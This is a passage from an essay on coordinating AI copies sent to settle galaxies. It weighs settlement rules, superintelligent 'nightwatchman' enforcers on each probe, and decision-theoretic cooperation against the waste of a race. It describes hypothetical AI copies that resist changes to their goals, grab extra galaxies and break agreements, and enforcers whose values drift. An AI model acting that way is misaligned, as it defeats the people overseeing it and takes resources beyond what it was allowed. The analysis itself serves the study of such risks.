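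Disputes will arise that no map covers, for instance over a galaxy the builders didn't know about. For copies whose methods have diverged, *AGI and Lock-in* relies on a settlement algorithm that all of them carry and preserve perfectly. Copies with the same goal would be glad to follow it, since a quick settlement serves that goal. If their goals differed, they would still have the algorithm intact but would lose that reason to follow it. A copy would then comply if it expected to gain more by accepting the ruling than by breaking it, or if somebody could force it to.

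The rule could also cause the race it was supposed to prevent. If it awards unforeseen galaxies to the first arrival, every copy will build fast probes in case one turns up. A random draw gives no copy a reason to hurry. A rule that gives each galaxy to whoever would use it best depends on information from the claimants, who would have reason to exaggerate.

### Settling first and diverging later

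Identical copies could also settle all the galaxies first, and become different only when nothing remains to race for. Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". On this plan, the copies would need to coordinate only during that era.

Suppose Copy 9 sets out as a happiness-maximizer with instructions to adopt the wilderness view on arrival. If it cares only about happiness, it will resist the change. If it already cares about wilderness, it has the same reason to grab extra galaxies during the journey as it would have after arriving.

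The builders might avoid this by assigning the final goals at random. Every copy would start with the same uncertain goal, such as 60 per cent confidence in pleasure, 30 per cent in achievement and 10 per cent in wilderness, and would draw its final goal only after all the galaxies had owners. Before the draw, no copy could favour its own final goal, because it wouldn't know what that goal would be. But the copies would still have to want the draw to happen, and copies that valued galaxies additively wouldn't want it.

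Even if every galaxy already has an owner, a copy that has just acquired a new goal may want its neighbour's galaxy. Delaying new goals until the galaxies lose contact would prevent this, but that takes 100 billion years or more, and in the meantime any flaw the copies share would do damage everywhere. Gravity also holds some galaxies together permanently, so these would never lose contact. The builders could give all the copies in each gravitationally bound group the same goal and let goals differ between groups, so that copies that can always reach one another would have no reason to fight.

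### An enforcer in every galaxy

If the copies cannot be trusted to keep an agreement, something would have to enforce it. JordanStone considers a legal limit on how much any civilization may own, set just below the amount it would need to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Only an enforcer would be allowed to own more, which would make it strong enough to stop anyone who exceeded the limit. JordanStone meant the limit to prevent vacuum collapse, but it would also make it pointless for a copy to race to a galaxy it could not keep.

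The scheme has several weak points. Two civilizations could each stay under the limit and pool their resources. The enforcer would have to spread itself widely enough to respond quickly and still be able to concentrate its strength. Its values might drift, or it might cause the disaster itself. JordanStone also considers having neighbours jointly contain any civilization that breaks the limit, without a special enforcer. But with billions of civilizations, some would eventually decide the limit was foolish and join together to ignore it.

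Distance also makes punishment slow. In an earlier message in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson explained that the effort needed to catch settlers who slip ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. He and Wei Dai agreed that this was the hardest part of enforcement, and Dai concluded that the enforcers would have to be settlers in the same area.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) builds on that idea. Each probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anything else in the new settlement. It would stop any probe from leaving if the probe carried no copy of the nightwatchman or if the launch would break rules against racing. Otherwise, the inhabitants could live as they liked. They could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between galaxies, which would help copies with different goals trade.

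Forethought stresses that the nightwatchmen must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race, because settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower an enforcer sent after them. This favours delaying departure until the design is ready, and on Ord's figures even a million-year delay would lose very little.

Forethought admits that a bug shared by identical enforcers ("nightwatchmen") would be disastrous, since they would be the stronger party in every settlement. But using a different design in each galaxy would make it more likely that at least one is flawed, and one unguarded galaxy may be enough to restart the race.

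The builders could instead put two designs in each galaxy and let a probe leave only if both approve, much as Copy 5 might consult two planning programs before a drastic step. If each design had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. The real chance would probably be higher, because even separately built designs can share flaws.

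The more the enforcers enforce, the more they have in common. A ban on racing can be defined by speeds, fuel and destinations, and it works the same way whether or not software minds can suffer. Forethought also wants its nightwatchmen to prevent astronomical suffering, which requires knowing which beings can suffer. If the builders' definition of those beings leaves out software minds, every nightwatchman will ignore the factories, just as ten copies with one flawed goal would. A narrow rule leaves less room for a shared mistake about values, but it also allows cruelty within each galaxy.

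Enforcing even a narrow rule requires very powerful nightwatchmen. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only the agreed code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had lost contact and could no longer race each other. That would limit how long flawed nightwatchmen could rule.

### Copies that can predict one another

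Copies that still think alike might avoid a race without any enforcer. Suppose two of them are deciding how fast to travel to an empty galaxy. If both travel slowly, they get half of it each. If both race, they burn half of it and get a quarter each. If only one races, it gets nine tenths of the galaxy and the other gets nothing.

A copy that knows the other will reason exactly as it does can ignore the cases in which they choose differently. It compares a half with a quarter, and travels slowly. The argument tolerates some difference between them. If *m* is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, travelling slowly is worth 0.5*m* and racing is worth

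0.25*m* + 0.9(1 − *m*)

Travelling slowly is better when *m* is above about 78 per cent.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some hold that agents should count only what their choices cause, and Copy 3's choice has no effect on a copy millions of light years away. On that view, racing is better whatever the other copy does. If the other copy holds back, racing gets Copy 3 0.9 instead of a half, and if the other copy races, it gets a quarter instead of nothing. Builders who wanted to rely on this safeguard would have to make sure the copies accepted the reasoning behind it.

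They would also have to choose carefully what to vary, because the differences that protect best against shared design flaws also weaken the safeguard against racing the most. Copies built by separate teams, with different planning methods, are less likely to share a flaw but are worse at predicting one another. Copies with different goals but the same decision procedure could still reason the same way.

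### How much waste is independence worth?

Suppose again that each of the ten galaxies has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that racing wastes a fraction *b* of every galaxy. If value adds up across galaxies, identical copies still produce 9 good galaxies on average, while independent copies produce the equivalent of 9(1 − *b*). Any waste makes independence worse, unless good galaxies can help bad ones.

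If value grows with the square root of the number of good galaxies, identical copies are worth 2.85 and independent ones about 3.00 × √(1 − *b*). Independence is then better only if racing burns less than about 10 per cent. Other valuations give other limits:

| What matters | Most that racing can burn before independence stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| The average number of good galaxies | Nothing |
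| The same number, with cautious weights that square each probability | about 4.7% |
| The average number, if good galaxies can rescue half the bad ones | about 5.3% |
| The square root of the number of good galaxies | about 9.7% |
| The average number, if good galaxies can rescue all the bad ones | 10% |
| Having at least one good galaxy, however depleted | Almost everything |

These limits overstate the value of independence, because they assume that differences between the copies make their failures fully independent, and they leave out hazards that any one galaxy could trigger for all. If half of each galaxy's risk remains shared, the limit under the square-root valuation falls from 9.7 to about 5 per cent.

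Varying the copies' goals can justify more waste than varying their engineering, because the builders may be much less sure of their goal. Under the square-root valuation, giving eight galaxies to the pleasure view and two to the achievement view was worth 2.12, compared with 1.90 for pleasure alone. This split would remain better until racing wasted 20 per cent of every galaxy.

Nobody knows how many resources a race would burn, and Forethought calls the amount "pretty unclear". A race to other galaxies might use relatively little. Sandberg and Armstrong earlier sketched a way to send probes to every reachable galaxy using a small part of one solar system, though they did not design it for speed. Even a racer that burned a thousand stars would use only a hundred-millionth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars.

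Competition for the stars inside a galaxy could use up far more resources, because it would involve the many short hops and many generations of Hanson's model. Builders who want variety should therefore give each galaxy a single owner and let owners differ from galaxy to galaxy. This would not limit how much the owners might use up in racing for the remaining galaxies. A copy that places no value on its rival's plans would still burn a billion stars to win a galaxy of 100 billion, if it thought the extra speed would decide the race.
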